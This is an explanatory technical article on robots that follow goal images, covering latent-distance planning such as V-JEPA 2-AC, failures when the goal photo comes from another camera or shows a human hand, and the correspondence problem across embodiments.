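# Goal images taken from a different camera viewpoint or a different body

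## What a goal image contains and how a robot uses it

A goal image is a picture of a finished result that a robot receives as its instruction. Someone who wants a cup on a plate gives the robot a photograph of the cup on the plate, and the robot moves until the live image from its own camera resembles the photograph. This is a form of goal-conditioned robot learning, in which one system handles many tasks and takes a description of the wanted outcome as input. The description can also be a sentence, which people often find easier to give, but a picture shows more exactly where the cup should go. A robot can also learn to follow pictures from video that nobody has labelled with words.

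In most experiments, the camera that supplies the robot's live images (the live camera) also takes the goal image, which shows the same robot at the end of the job. A user at home might instead photograph the goal with a phone from across the table, or photograph their own hand setting down the cup. Then the camera that took the goal image (the goal camera) differs from the live camera, or the body in the image is not the robot's. How much this hurts the robot's performance depends on what an image records and how the robot compares two images.

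### What the picture fixes

We can treat an image as a function $I(r, w, c)$, where $r$ is the robot's pose (its joint angles and gripper opening), $w$ is the state of the rest of the world, including the cup and the lighting, and $c$ is the camera's position, direction and lens. The robot's body is not a variable because it never changes for any one robot. The live image is $I(r, w, c)$ and the goal image is $I(r_g, w_g, c_g)$.

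The user usually cares only about $w_g$, and often only about a small part of it, such as the cup being on the plate, wherever the arm ends up. But the picture specifies all three arguments. It shows the angle of the elbow as clearly as the position of the cup, and nothing in it indicates that the elbow doesn't matter.

*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) lists the conditions under which several simulated benchmark tasks count as solved. In the cube task, where an arm carries a block, the only requirement is that the block be within 4 cm of its goal position. In a stacking task, the hand must also be within 2 cm of its goal position. The robot gets the same kind of goal image in both tasks, and the image does not show that the hand's position matters only in the stacking task.

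*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) also points out that a single view cannot fully specify the task of lifting an object to a point in space, because positions at different depths can look alike. The paper therefore defines such tasks with views from two webcams set at different angles.

### From pixels to embeddings

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, but this works badly because the arm and its shadow cover far more pixels than a small object does. A robot that minimises pixel error therefore tends to put its arm where it was in the goal image and leave the object unmoved. Ebert and colleagues describe this as a common failure. In the notation above, pixel error depends mostly on $r$, but the user wanted $w$.

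Their system grew out of a line of work known as visual foresight, which is where the current way of planning with pictures took shape. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, trained a network on 50,000 pushing attempts by ten robot arms to predict the coming camera frames from the present ones and a series of arm commands. At run time the system sampled many command sequences, predicted where each would move the object, executed the first command of the best one, and began again with a fresh camera frame. The goal was not yet a picture. A user picked a pixel on an object and a second pixel where it should go. (Goal images themselves are older: Finn and Levine cite earlier work that used them, either on simple synthetic images or without showing that it carried over to new objects.)

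Two years later, Ebert and colleagues added goal images to the loop and avoided raw pixel error in two ways, both of which require more from the user than a single photograph. In the first, the user marks points in the goal image, a registration network finds the corresponding points in the live image, and the cost counts only those points. On 20 long-distance pushes, this method succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 45% with a standard tracking program and 20% when the system relied on its own predictions to follow the object. In the second, the user provides a few pictures of success and a classifier learns what they have in common, so it can learn to ignore the arm.

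Most later systems compare embeddings instead. An encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings is called the latent distance. Researchers hope that embeddings reflect objects and their arrangement better than the colours of single pixels do.

Some encoders produce one vector for the whole image. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), for example, the vector has 192 entries, and the latent distance is the squared Euclidean distance between the vectors of the two images:

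$$d(I, I_g) = \lVert E(I) - E(I_g) \rVert_2^2$$

Other encoders keep the layout of the image. They cut it into a grid of patches and produce a vector for each, and the distance compares every patch with the patch at the same place in the goal image. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, write the mean squared error as

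$$c(z, z_g) = \frac{1}{ND} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left( z_{ij} - z_{g,ij} \right)^2$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of patch $i$, and $z_{g,ij}$ is its counterpart in the goal. Their encoder yields $N = 256$ patches with $D = 1280$ numbers each.

Because both embeddings share the index $i$, the formula compares patches at the same position in the two images, such as top left with top left, whatever they show. If the cup stands three patches to the right of its place in the goal, the error rises both at that place and where the cup stands. Modern encoders let information pass between patches, but the comparison still runs position by position. A single vector has no such grid, and how it changes when the cup or camera shifts depends entirely on what the encoder learned.

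Neither form of the distance has a term that measures only the cup. Every number contributes to the total, and the encoder's training determines how much of it comes from $r$, $w$ and $c$.

### Cost, reward or input

A planner can choose the robot's actions by minimizing the latent distance. This requires a world model, a network that predicts the next image or embedding from the current one and an action. The planner tries action sequences in the world model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal embedding. A new task requires a new goal image but no retraining.

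In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the same distance can serve as a reward, which is higher the smaller the distance after an action. The system then learns a policy, a network that maps what the robot sees directly to an action, and any fault in the distance affects what the policy learns. Some researchers instead train a critic, a network that estimates from experience how many steps remain to the goal. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) compared latent distance and the critic's estimate as the quantity for the same planner to minimise, in a simulated pair of rooms with a connecting door. For goals 100 steps away, the planner using one world model reached 13% with latent distance and 73% with the critic. With a second world model, it did about equally well using latent distance (52%) or the critic (49%), so the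 critic does not always help.

A policy can also use a goal image without computing a distance, by taking it as a second input alongside the live image and outputting an action. Octo, a publicly available robot policy, works this way. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) adapted Octo to their arm by hindsight relabelling. They took a stretch of recorded robot motion, treated a frame up to 20 steps ahead as the goal, and trained the network to reproduce the recorded actions. Goals made this way always show the same arm through the same camera as the rest of the input. So although the policy doesn't explicitly compare embeddings, it has not been trained on a goal image from a different viewpoint or with a different body.

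### One planning step in V-JEPA 2-AC

The main system in the same paper, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a planner. It is worth describing in detail because it ran on real robot arms in two laboratories that contributed none of its training data.

Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people remotely controlling a Franka arm, a seven-joint research arm fitted here with a two-finger gripper. They used only the views from the camera to the left of the arm. The recordings had no task labels and included failures. With each frame, the predictor also received the gripper's position, orientation and opening, seven numbers in all.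 An action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next.

To choose an action, the system proceeds as follows.

1. The encoder turns the live image and the goal image into two grids of 16 by 16 patch embeddings, with 1408 numbers per patch.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random from a bell curve centred on no movement. A cap limits each to about 13 cm of hand travel.
3. For every candidate, the predictor computes the embedding of the image that should follow.
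4. The planner adds up the absolute differences between each predicted grid and the goal grid, and keeps the ten candidates with the smallest totals.
5. It fits a new bell curve to those ten, draws again, and repeats the cycle for ten rounds in all. The centre of the final curve is the chosen action.
6. The arm executes that action, the camera takes a new live image, and the whole procedure starts over.

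The repeated drawing and refitting is called the cross-entropy method, a general search technique that needs a way to score candidates but no gradients. Starting over after each action is called replanning, or model-predictive control, and it lets the robot correct for prediction errors, which can be large. In one reaching test, the latent distance was lowest for a move of about 5 cm in the right direction, when the goal was actually 10 cm away. Repeated steps still brought the hand to within 4 cm of the goal.

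Each action requires 8,000 predictions and takes 16 seconds on one graphics card. Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a video-generation model, in the same loop. It took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many samples, and never grasped the cup.

The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo (goal as policy input) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) |
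|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The pick-and-place figures depended on a person supplying three goal images in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. These were necessary because the planner looked only one action ahead and could choose only moves that immediately brought the camera picture closer to the goal image. The system pursued the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four. The figures also come from only ten trials per cell.

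For these results, the researchers tried several camera positions by hand, because they had found the model sensitive to them, and then kept the camera in one place for all tasks. The goal and live images therefore shared a camera, $c_g = c$, and every robot was a Franka arm with the same make of gripper. The arm could always reach a pose and bring about a state of the world that would make the live image match the goal image almost exactly.

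### The scheme in 2026

Researchers still plan this way. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method to minimise the squared latent distance between the predicted final state and the goal image, then replans. Its tasks range from navigation to arm manipulation. The planner in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* uses the same method with 300 candidates, 30 rounds and a five-action plan. Sommer and Schilling describe Euclidean distance to the goal embedding as the typical score for JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) models, which predict embeddings rather than pixels.

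Much of the recent criticism concerns the distance rather than the loop. Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested a ball that must pass through a doorway to reach its goal. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, the scene looks much like success, but the ball still has a long way to travel. Planning on the raw distance solved 54% of 50 cases. They then fitted a small network that adjusts the embeddings before the comparison, and success rose to 98% with the encoder and the world model unchanged, which indicates that the distance caused most of the failures. Sommer and Schilling give a mathematical reason not to expect a better distance by default. Stretching the embedding space along any direction and adjusting the predictor to match changes the distances but leaves the predictions exactly as accurate. Two equally accurate world models can therefore differ in which of two goals they place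 nearer.

Hara and Suzuki tried to read the hand's position out of the embeddings of four models on the stacking task. The typical error ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 cm, while success required 2 cm accuracy. Extra training on the hand's position cut one model's error from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm but did not raise its success rate. Training on hand and object together raised the rate by 5 points from a base of 30%. It seems that an embedding can encode a quantity precisely without the distance between embeddings reflecting it well. The goal in these experiments was a later frame of the same recording, so the distance fell short even when camera and body matched perfectly.

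*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor to V-JEPA 2-AC on real hardware, with up to 8 billion parameters and training data from 12 kinds of robot. The system plans towards a single image of the final state and dispenses with intermediate images. On a Franka arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. A comparison model that takes written instructions succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but no lifts. The researchers suggest it may have failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data, and they caution that the two systems were trained too differently for a direct comparison. To make a goal image, they ran the arm through a preset motion, placed the object by hand where the gripper could hold it, and recorded the image on the same robot that would later have to reproduce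 it.

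## A goal photographed by another camera

A change of camera can mean three situations, and robots fail in them for different reasons. In the first, a single camera takes both the goal image and the live images, so $c_g = c$, but it stands where no camera stood during training. In the second, the live camera stays on a tripod or a wall and somebody takes the goal image from elsewhere with another camera, so $c_g \neq c$ whatever the robot does. In the third, the live camera rides on the robot, as it does on a wheeled household robot, so $c$ changes with $r$. The robot can then often move to where the photographer stood, and getting there may be the whole task.

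Photographing a tabletop job with a phone creates the situation with two fixed cameras, which researchers seem to have tested least.

### One camera in an unfamiliar place

If the goal and live images come from the same camera, the finished job looks the same in both, whatever the angle. The difficulty is predicting how an action will change the image. V-JEPA 2-AC, the planner described above, receives commands in coordinates fixed to the robot's base but receives no information about the camera's position. To predict the image that follows a command to move 5 cm forward, the network has to infer from the live image which direction is forward. Assran and colleagues note that the base is often outside the frame, so the image may not contain enough information to determine that direction.

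They measured the resulting error by moving a camera around the table from roughly 35 to 85 degrees, where 0 degrees is the robot's base and 90 degrees is to the left of it. They chose that range because the training videos came from cameras on the robot's left, so the test positions were probably not very different from the training ones.

At each position, the arm made a 201-step trajectory of random movements in the horizontal plane. This gave 200 pairs of neighbouring frames with a known movement between them. For each pair, the researchers treated the later frame as the goal, found the action that minimised the latent distance, and compared it with the action the arm had really taken. They put the inferred actions into a matrix $A$ and the true ones into a matrix $B$, each with 200 rows and two columns, and looked for the linear map that best turns one into the other:

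$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W} \lVert AW - B \rVert_2$$

The mean absolute error was about 1.6 cm at all camera positions, for true moves of about 5 cm, which Assran and colleagues read as a sign of systematic error. $W^\star$ was close to a rotation. Its condition number was about 1.5, so it stretches one direction about 1.5 times as much as another, whereas a pure rotation has a condition number of 1. The researchers discarded the stretch and kept the rotation angle, $\theta$, which was almost a linear function of the camera's position. Moving the camera around the table therefore rotates the planner's actions by a roughly proportional amount.

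Some trigonometry shows what this costs. Suppose the hand is a distance $D$ from its goal and takes a step of length $s$ that should point straight at the goal but is off by $\theta$. The new distance is

$$D' = \sqrt{D^2 - 2Ds\cos\theta + s^2} \approx D - s\cos\theta \quad \text{when } D \gg s.$$

A 5 cm step therefore brings the hand 4.3 cm closer to the goal if the error is 30 degrees, 2.5 cm closer at 60 degrees and no closer at 90 degrees. At larger errors, the hand moves away. Below 90 degrees, replanning after every step still gets the hand close, but along a curved path about $1/\cos\theta$ times as long as the straight line, which is twice as long at 60 degrees. This fits the reaching tests, where every step brought the hand closer but by less than it could have.

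The sideways error is harder to tolerate because the arm usually grasped the cup by putting one finger inside the rim. With a rotation error of 30 degrees, a 5 cm step lands 2.5 cm to one side. Assran and colleagues warn that large rotation errors can lower success rates, but the experiment measured only the inferred directions, so we don't know how many more grasps would fail with a badly placed camera.

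They also propose a remedy, which they didn't try. A robot in a new place could make random movements, fit $W^\star$ from its own recordings, and rotate every later action accordingly. This needs no human labels, but a rotation alone would leave the stretch uncorrected, and the robot would have to repeat the procedure whenever someone moved the camera.

Performance got worse when Assran and colleagues trained on the left and right cameras together without giving the model the camera's position, though they don't report by how much. A likely reason is that when the arm reaches forward, its hand moves leftward in the image from a camera on its left and rightward from a camera on its right. If the network can't distinguish the two cameras, its best prediction is somewhere between the two movements. A later section discusses models that receive the camera's position as an input.

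In *DUET-DINO*, Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues (2026) tested similar planners on a simulated arm with the side camera moved by up to 20 cm horizontally and 10 cm vertically and turned by up to 11.5 degrees. They had the arm reach for a banana 30 times. Planners that used only the side camera never succeeded, while those that also used a camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 40% to 67% of runs, depending on the encoder and the design. A wrist camera moves with the hand, so a command changes its image in the same way wherever the side camera stands.

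The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the side-only planners may have been unable to reach the banana even before anyone moved the camera. With the camera in its usual place, they reached only about a fifth of the objects, mostly those near the arm's resting position, and the two examples Nilavadi and colleagues give are a mug and a yogurt cup. It is also unclear whether the goal images came from the shifted camera or the original one. If they came from the original, the test would involve two cameras.

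The clearest evidence from real robots concerns policies that receive no goal image, which can still fail most of the time when the camera is in an unfamiliar position. In *VistaBot* (2026), moving the camera by 45 degrees cut the average success rate of the ACT policy from 79% to 15–18% and that of π0 from 87% to 22–28%. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 3.1% success for a policy trained from a single viewpoint and 68.1% for one that also learned where the gripper and objects were relative to the camera.

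### Two fixed cameras

Suppose a robot's live camera looks over its shoulder at a table with a mug in the middle. The user wants the mug at the far left corner, as the robot sees it. They put it there, photograph it from the opposite side of the table, and return it to the middle. In the photograph, the mug is on the right, and low in the frame because it is close to the photographer. With the mug in that same corner, the robot's live image would show it on the left and high in the frame.

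If the encoder gives a mug similar numbers from the front and the back, a patch-by-patch distance is smallest when the mug is in the same place in both images, which here is the lower right. The planner will therefore favour moving the mug to the near right corner, diagonally opposite the one the user chose. The walls and table edges differ between the images, but that adds roughly the same amount to every candidate's score and doesn't change the ranking.

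This failure is worse than the rotated steps of V-JEPA 2-AC. When the goal image and the robot's current image come from the same camera, the distance is still smallest at the true goal, and replanning can bring the robot there by a longer route. If the images come from different cameras, the distance may be smallest at the wrong arrangement of the world. Replanning then takes the robot to the wrong place, and a more accurate world model would take it there more reliably.

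Even a small change in camera angle can matter. With a lens that covers 60 degrees and a grid 16 patches wide, each patch covers a little under 4 degrees, so turning the phone by that much shifts the whole scene by one patch. An encoder may tolerate this shift because neighbouring patches often look alike. It may also record that the mug is beside the plate, which is true from any side. Experiments are needed to show how much this helps.

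Few studies have directly tested robot arms with goal images from a different camera. Assran and colleagues used one fixed camera for both goal and live images, and Nilavadi and colleagues specify each task with goal images from the corresponding camera views. Their two-camera planner also needs a goal image from the wrist camera, which a user with a phone cannot supply.

The closest direct test is in the video game Minecraft. *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to accept a goal from a human's viewpoint. The person picks an image and marks the target object's pixels in it, and the agent has to reach or use that object while seeing the world from a different viewpoint. The network receives 196 patches from each image and can relate any patch in one to any patch in the other, rather than computing a patch-by-patch distance.

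Trained only to imitate human play, the agent succeeded in 65% of trials, averaged over three tasks. The researchers then trained it to also predict whether the target was visible in its own image, which raised success to 71%. When they added a third objective, predicting where in that image the target was, success rose to 94%. The network could evidently learn to match the views, but it learned this poorly from recorded actions alone.

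In one demonstration, the person and the agent stood on opposite sides of a house, with a hay bale visible only to the person. The agent found the bale, sometimes going round one side of the house and sometimes the other. Cai and colleagues also examined which patches the network related to each other and found that it matched background landmarks across the two views. But when the views differed greatly, the agent sometimes stopped one step short of its target. Replacing the goal view with the agent's current view reduced this problem. The researchers suspect that such large differences were rare in training.

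A robot arm with a fixed camera faces a harder task than the Minecraft agent, which can walk around until its view resembles the person's. The person also marks the object that matters for the agent, whereas an ordinary goal image leaves the robot to find the object and work out where it should go. The later *Attacca* (2026) tests agents with marked goal images from a different Minecraft world. Such an image can show what kind of object to look for but not where it is.

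### A camera that rides on the robot

Most research with moving cameras concerns image-goal navigation. A robot, usually simulated, starts at a random place in a building it hasn't seen, receives a photograph, and must find where it was taken. In the simplest version, the goal camera has the same height and lens as the robot's camera, so the robot can reproduce the goal image exactly by standing in the right spot.

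Krantz, Lee and colleagues objected in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) that users would then have to take their pictures with the robot's camera, at the robot's height. Their benchmark draws the goal camera's height at random between 0.8 and 1.5 metres and its horizontal field of view between 60 and 120 degrees. The robot's camera is at 1.31 metres and covers 58 degrees. Because its field of view is just below the goal camera's range, the robot can't exactly reproduce any goal image, wherever it stands.

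Krantz and colleagues changed the definition of success to suit the independent goal camera. The photograph now identifies an object rather than a view, so the robot can succeed by stopping within 10 cm of any nearby position from which the object is visible. A network trained by trial and error for 3.5 billion steps succeeded in only 5.5% of the validation episodes. But those episodes took place in unfamiliar buildings, and the team reports no matching run with identical cameras, so we can't tell how many of the failures were caused by the difference in cameras. *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (2023) keeps the goal camera independent and narrows the robot's view to 42 degrees.

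*RSRNav* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes goal images taken with the robot's kind of camera ("agent-matched") from those taken with a person's ("user-matched"). It reports that existing methods perform much worse when the viewpoints differ between training and use. The RSRNav system calculates the similarity between every position in the goal image and every position in the live image. If the bed in the goal image resembles something at the left of the live image, the robot has a reason to turn left, even if the bed was in the middle of the goal image. A minimal version that gives the policy just two numbers, the similarity of the left halves and of the right halves, outperformed a baseline that received the full features of both images.

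Deng, Yuan and Fang (2026), in *AnyImageNav*, go further and calculate where the goal camera was. Their robot explores until its view resembles the goal image. A network that reconstructs 3D geometry from photographs then checks whether the goal image fits the robot's recent views. If it does, a second such network estimates the goal camera's position and direction. The system uses views from at least three known positions to convert this estimate into the robot's map coordinates. The robot then drives there, updating the estimate whenever the match improves.

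On Gibson, a collection of scanned buildings, the robot succeeded in 93.1% of episodes, compared with 92.9% for the best earlier method. Success means stopping within a metre of the goal, so these rates don't show that the robot recovered the goal view much more closely than before. The average error in its final heading fell from 10.2 to 3.4 degrees, and the error in position from 0.50 to 0.27 metres. In exchange, the robot took longer routes, and the system also needs a depth sensor and a record of the robot's own movements.

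On the benchmark with independent goal cameras, the robot succeeded in 82.6% of 1,000 episodes, with average errors of 0.21 metres and 1.2 degrees. Deng and colleagues describe these as averages over all episodes, but the figures probably leave out some failures. If the episodes in which the robot never found the goal ended five metres away on average, they alone would raise the mean error to 0.23 metres.

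They sorted the 174 failed episodes by cause.

| Cause of failure | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of the goal camera's pose | 55 | 31.6% |
| Goal not found | 46 | 26.4% |
| Robot stuck | 34 | 19.5% |
| Match accepted in the wrong place | 26 | 15.0% |
| Match rejected in the right place | 13 | 7.5% |

Just over half the failures, 94 of 174, involve relating the goal image to the robot's own views. The wrong matches occurred mostly in buildings with repeated features, such as identically decorated rooms. Wrong pose estimates often came from views that were too similar to one another to determine the geometry. The other failures involve exploring and driving, problems a robot would face even with a camera identical to the photographer's.

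*Planning with the Views* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the driving problem by giving general-purpose vision-language models a camera that can move and rotate freely through scans of real rooms. The model had to estimate where a target image had been taken, to within half a metre and 30 degrees. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 21.3% of the time with ten turns and 23.2% with thirty. Newer models may do better, and training one small model on its own exploration raised its success rate from 2.5% to 47.8%.

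More than 90% of the successes came only after the target view had become observable. The models mostly moved the camera until they happened to see the target and then matched it, and they rarely worked out beforehand where the picture was taken from. A robot arm with a fixed camera can't search this way, so it would need to work out the viewpoint from the picture, which Wang and colleagues found to be the models' weakest ability.

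## A goal shown by another body, and what counts as doing the same thing

People who photograph a finished job often leave their own hand in the picture. Even if the robot works out exactly where the camera stood, it can't make its live image match the photograph, because its camera sees a two-fingered metal gripper instead of a human hand.

We now add a subscript to $I(r, w, c)$ to show whose body is in the image, $R for the robot and $H$ for a person. The live image is then $I_R(r, w, c)$ and the goal image is $I_H(r_g, w_g, c_g)$. The pose $r_g$ is now a list of human joint angles, and $r$ is a shorter list of robot joint angles, so the equation $r = r_g$ has no meaning until someone decides which robot joint corresponds to which human joint.

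### Four differences between two bodies

Roboticists call an agent's body its embodiment. Two embodiments can differ in appearance, in shape and joints, in dynamics and in strategy.

A difference in appearance, such as skin instead of metal, changes the image but not what the robot can do. Two arms that are identical except for their paint colour differ only in appearance.

A body's shape and joints determine which poses and grasps are possible. A human hand has five fingers, while most grippers have two. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vacuum gripper and a parallel-jaw gripper, which take hold of the same object in quite different ways. Even parts that seem to correspond may function differently. *Translation as a Bridging Action* (2026) argues that the rotations of a human wrist don't have the same meaning for a parallel gripper. If so, the robot can copy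 mainly the hand's movement through space.

Two bodies of the same shape can differ in their dynamics, meaning how fast they can move and how much force they can apply. A still image does not show this difference. In one experiment, people tracing a circle with a hand-held copy of a robot's gripper often moved faster than the robot's arm could.

Strategy is the way a body goes about the job, and it usually follows from the other differences. Zakka and colleagues imagine asking for five pens in a cup. A human hand would probably scoop up all five and drop them in together, while a two-fingered gripper might have to carry them one at a time. The final images show the same arrangement of pens, but the intermediate images differ because only the gripper passes through a stage with one pen in the cup and four on the table. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example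 with a plate. A person slides their fingers underneath and lifts it, but a gripper may do better to push it across the table.

### The correspondence problem

If the robot can't do exactly what the person did, we need to know what would count as doing the same thing. Researchers who study animal behaviour had already faced this question, because they have to judge whether one animal has copied another. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* covers both animals and robots. They began this work in 1998 and named the question the correspondence problem, which is also the title of a 2002 book chapter, *The Correspondence Problem*.

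They define a correspondence as a pair of relations, one between the states of the two agents and one between their sequences of actions. The pair has to satisfy one rule: if both agents start in corresponding states and carry out corresponding actions, they must end in corresponding states. The demonstrator passes through states $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ by means of action sequences $t_1, \ldots, t_k$. The imitator looks for its own states $x_i$ and action sequences $s_i$ that make the total mismatch as small as possible:

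$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i, t_i), (x_i, s_i)\big)$$

What counts as doing the same thing depends on $d$ and $k$. If $d$ ignores states, only the movements matter and the result is mimicry, whereas if it ignores actions, only the states along the way matter. $k$ sets how finely the imitator follows the demonstration, and with $k = 1$ only the end result counts. A single goal image is a demonstration with $k = 1$ and no actions.

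Nehaniv and Dautenhahn stress that no choice of $d$ is correct in itself, because different observers will accept different matches. When someone facing you raises their left arm, you could raise your left arm or, as in a mirror, your right. They also cite experiments in which dolphins copied human trainers. The dolphins used their tails where the humans used their legs, and wiggled their pectoral fins when the humans waved their forearms.

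For goal images, it helps to sort the possible matches into three readings, each a condition on $r$ and $w$.

The effect reading asks for the same result on the objects:

$$\phi(w) = \phi(w_g)$$

where $\phi$ picks out the part of the world that matters, such as the position of the cup. It places no condition on $r$.

The path reading asks the robot's hand or tool to go where the person's went:

$$T_R(r_t) = T_H(r_{g,t}) \quad \text{at every moment } t$$

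where $T_R$ and $T_H$ turn a pose into the position of the hand in space. With a still image, only the last moment is left. Somebody has to choose $T_H$. Pace and colleagues take the midpoint between the tips of the thumb and index finger as the position of the gripper, and judge from the distance between the two whether the gripper is open. The other three fingers drop out.

The posture reading asks for the same bodily configuration:

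$$r = M(r_g)$$

where $M$ is a rule that assigns human joints to robot joints. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, needed such a rule for simulated arms that move in a plane and leave a trail of paint. They measured the difference in posture as the average distance between corresponding joints. When one arm had twice as many joints as the other, they counted only every second one. They warn that the choice of measure can completely change the character of the imitation.

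The readings conflict when an imitator's arm is too long to match both the demonstrator's joint angles and the position of its tip. Suppose the demonstrator is an arm with two 20 cm segments, the upper one pointing along the table's edge and the elbow bent at a right angle. Its tip is 20 cm along the edge and 20 cm out from it. An imitator with two 30 cm segments that copies both angles puts its tip at 30 cm and 30 cm, which is 14 cm too far away. To put its tip in the right place, it has to swing its upper segment back by 17 degrees and bend its elbow by 124 degrees instead of 90.

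### A cup, a lid, a wave and a knot

A cup moved to a shelf is the easy case. The user wants the cup on the shelf, so the effect reading fits, and the hand is still holding the cup only because of when the photograph was taken. A robot that followed the path reading would finish with its gripper round the cup, and one that followed the posture reading might not move the cup at all. The path can still matter, for example when the cup is full and the robot has to keep it upright on the way. A photograph of the cup on the shelf doesn't show whether the person kept it upright.

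A goal image of a hand resting on a lid is harder to interpret. The person may have just closed the jar, in which case the robot should close it and withdraw. Or they may be holding the lid down while something inside boils, in which case the robot should keep holding it. The contact is a relation between $r$ and $w$, so to include it in the goal, $\phi(w) = \phi(w_g)$ has to become something like $\phi(r, w) = \phi(r_g, w_g)$. The path reading would at least put the gripper on the lid, but it would not settle how hard to press, because a hand leaning on a lid can look identical to one merely touching it.

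With a wave, the effect reading breaks down altogether. Nothing in the world changes apart from the body, so $\phi(w) = \phi(w_g)$ already holds before the robot moves, and a robot that wanted only the effect would stand still. Here the posture is the whole goal. It need not be an exact copy, however. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn note that a robot can wave or nod successfully without having the same number or type of joints as a person, and that a useful correspondence can cover arms while leaving out legs, which the robot may not have. (Robots that copy human posture from video come up in a later section.)

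For the knot that takes ten fingers, a two-finger gripper cannot follow all ten fingertip paths, and no rule $M$ can supply the missing eight fingers. That leaves the effect reading, under which the goal is clearly a cord with this knot in it. Whether the robot can reach that goal depends on how the cord behaves when released, which a photograph of the finished knot doesn't show. If the loops stay in place, the gripper may be able to tie the knot one loop at a time. If they spring open, it can't, at least not without clips or a second arm.

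### What a still image leaves open and a video adds

The robot can also compare the goal image with its live image before it starts. If the jar is open now and shut in the goal image, the user probably wants it closed. If the jar is already shut, the only thing left to explain is the hand, which suggests that the user wants the contact itself. But the user may instead have photographed a job that was already done.

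A raised hand in a still image could be a greeting, a request to stop or part of a stretch, and a second of video is usually enough to tell these apart. Video also shows the order of the steps, their speed, the route round an obstacle, and whether a hand touching a lid stayed there or was just leaving it.

But a video also shows more details that don't matter. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe someone who gets chocolate out of a container by unwrapping the paper without tearing it. An imitator could unwrap it just as carefully, or open the container any way it can. One recording doesn't show whether the care was part of the goal. Alissandrakis and colleagues had to decide by hand what counted as part of the goal when they had simulated chess pieces copy one another's movements. They could require a piece to match only the total displacement, the displacement of each move, or every square the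 other piece had slid across.

Several videos of the same job are more useful than one, because whatever stays the same across them is more likely to be the goal. When different bodies do the job, the effect on the objects stays the same even though the hand's path varies. Zakka and colleagues use this to learn a measure of progress, which a later section describes. Even a large set of ordinary videos doesn't directly show how hard somebody pressed.

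### Another way there, or no way at all

The chess pieces also illustrate the difference between following a demonstration and reaching its goal. Suppose a queen moves one square forward. A knight can't follow the same path, but it can reach that square in three moves, visiting two other squares on the way. A bishop can do neither, because it always stays on squares of one colour.

For a robot, the corresponding definitions are as follows. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, call a step from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ feasible if the robot has some action $a$ with

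$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a) > 0,$$

that is, some action that could produce it. A demonstration is feasible if every step is. A goal under the effect reading is reachable if the robot can get to at least one state $(r, w)$ with $\phi(w) = \phi(w_g)$, by whatever route. An infeasible demonstration can therefore end in a reachable goal, as it does with the five pens.

Most of the research estimates how feasible a demonstration is for a robot, so that a robot trained by imitation doesn't learn from examples it can't follow. Cao and Sadigh train a network on the robot's own random movements to predict which action leads from one state to the next. They then have a simulated robot replay the demonstration using the predicted actions, and measure how far it strays from the original. The feasibility score falls from 1 to 0 as the average distance grows from a lower to an upper threshold. They prefer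 this to a yes-or-no test because a demonstration that the robot can almost follow is still worth learning from.

The guesses can be poor, and errors build up during the replay. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, therefore replaced the network with a policy that learns by trial and error to stay as close to the demonstration as the body allows. A demonstration $\xi$ with states $s_t^d$ gets the score

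$$F(\xi) = \exp\left(\frac{-\sum_t \gamma^t \lVert s_t - s_t^d \rVert - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $s_t$ are the states the robot reached, $C$ makes the best demonstration score 1, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score drops. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight, because a robot that has left the path once tends to drift further from it.

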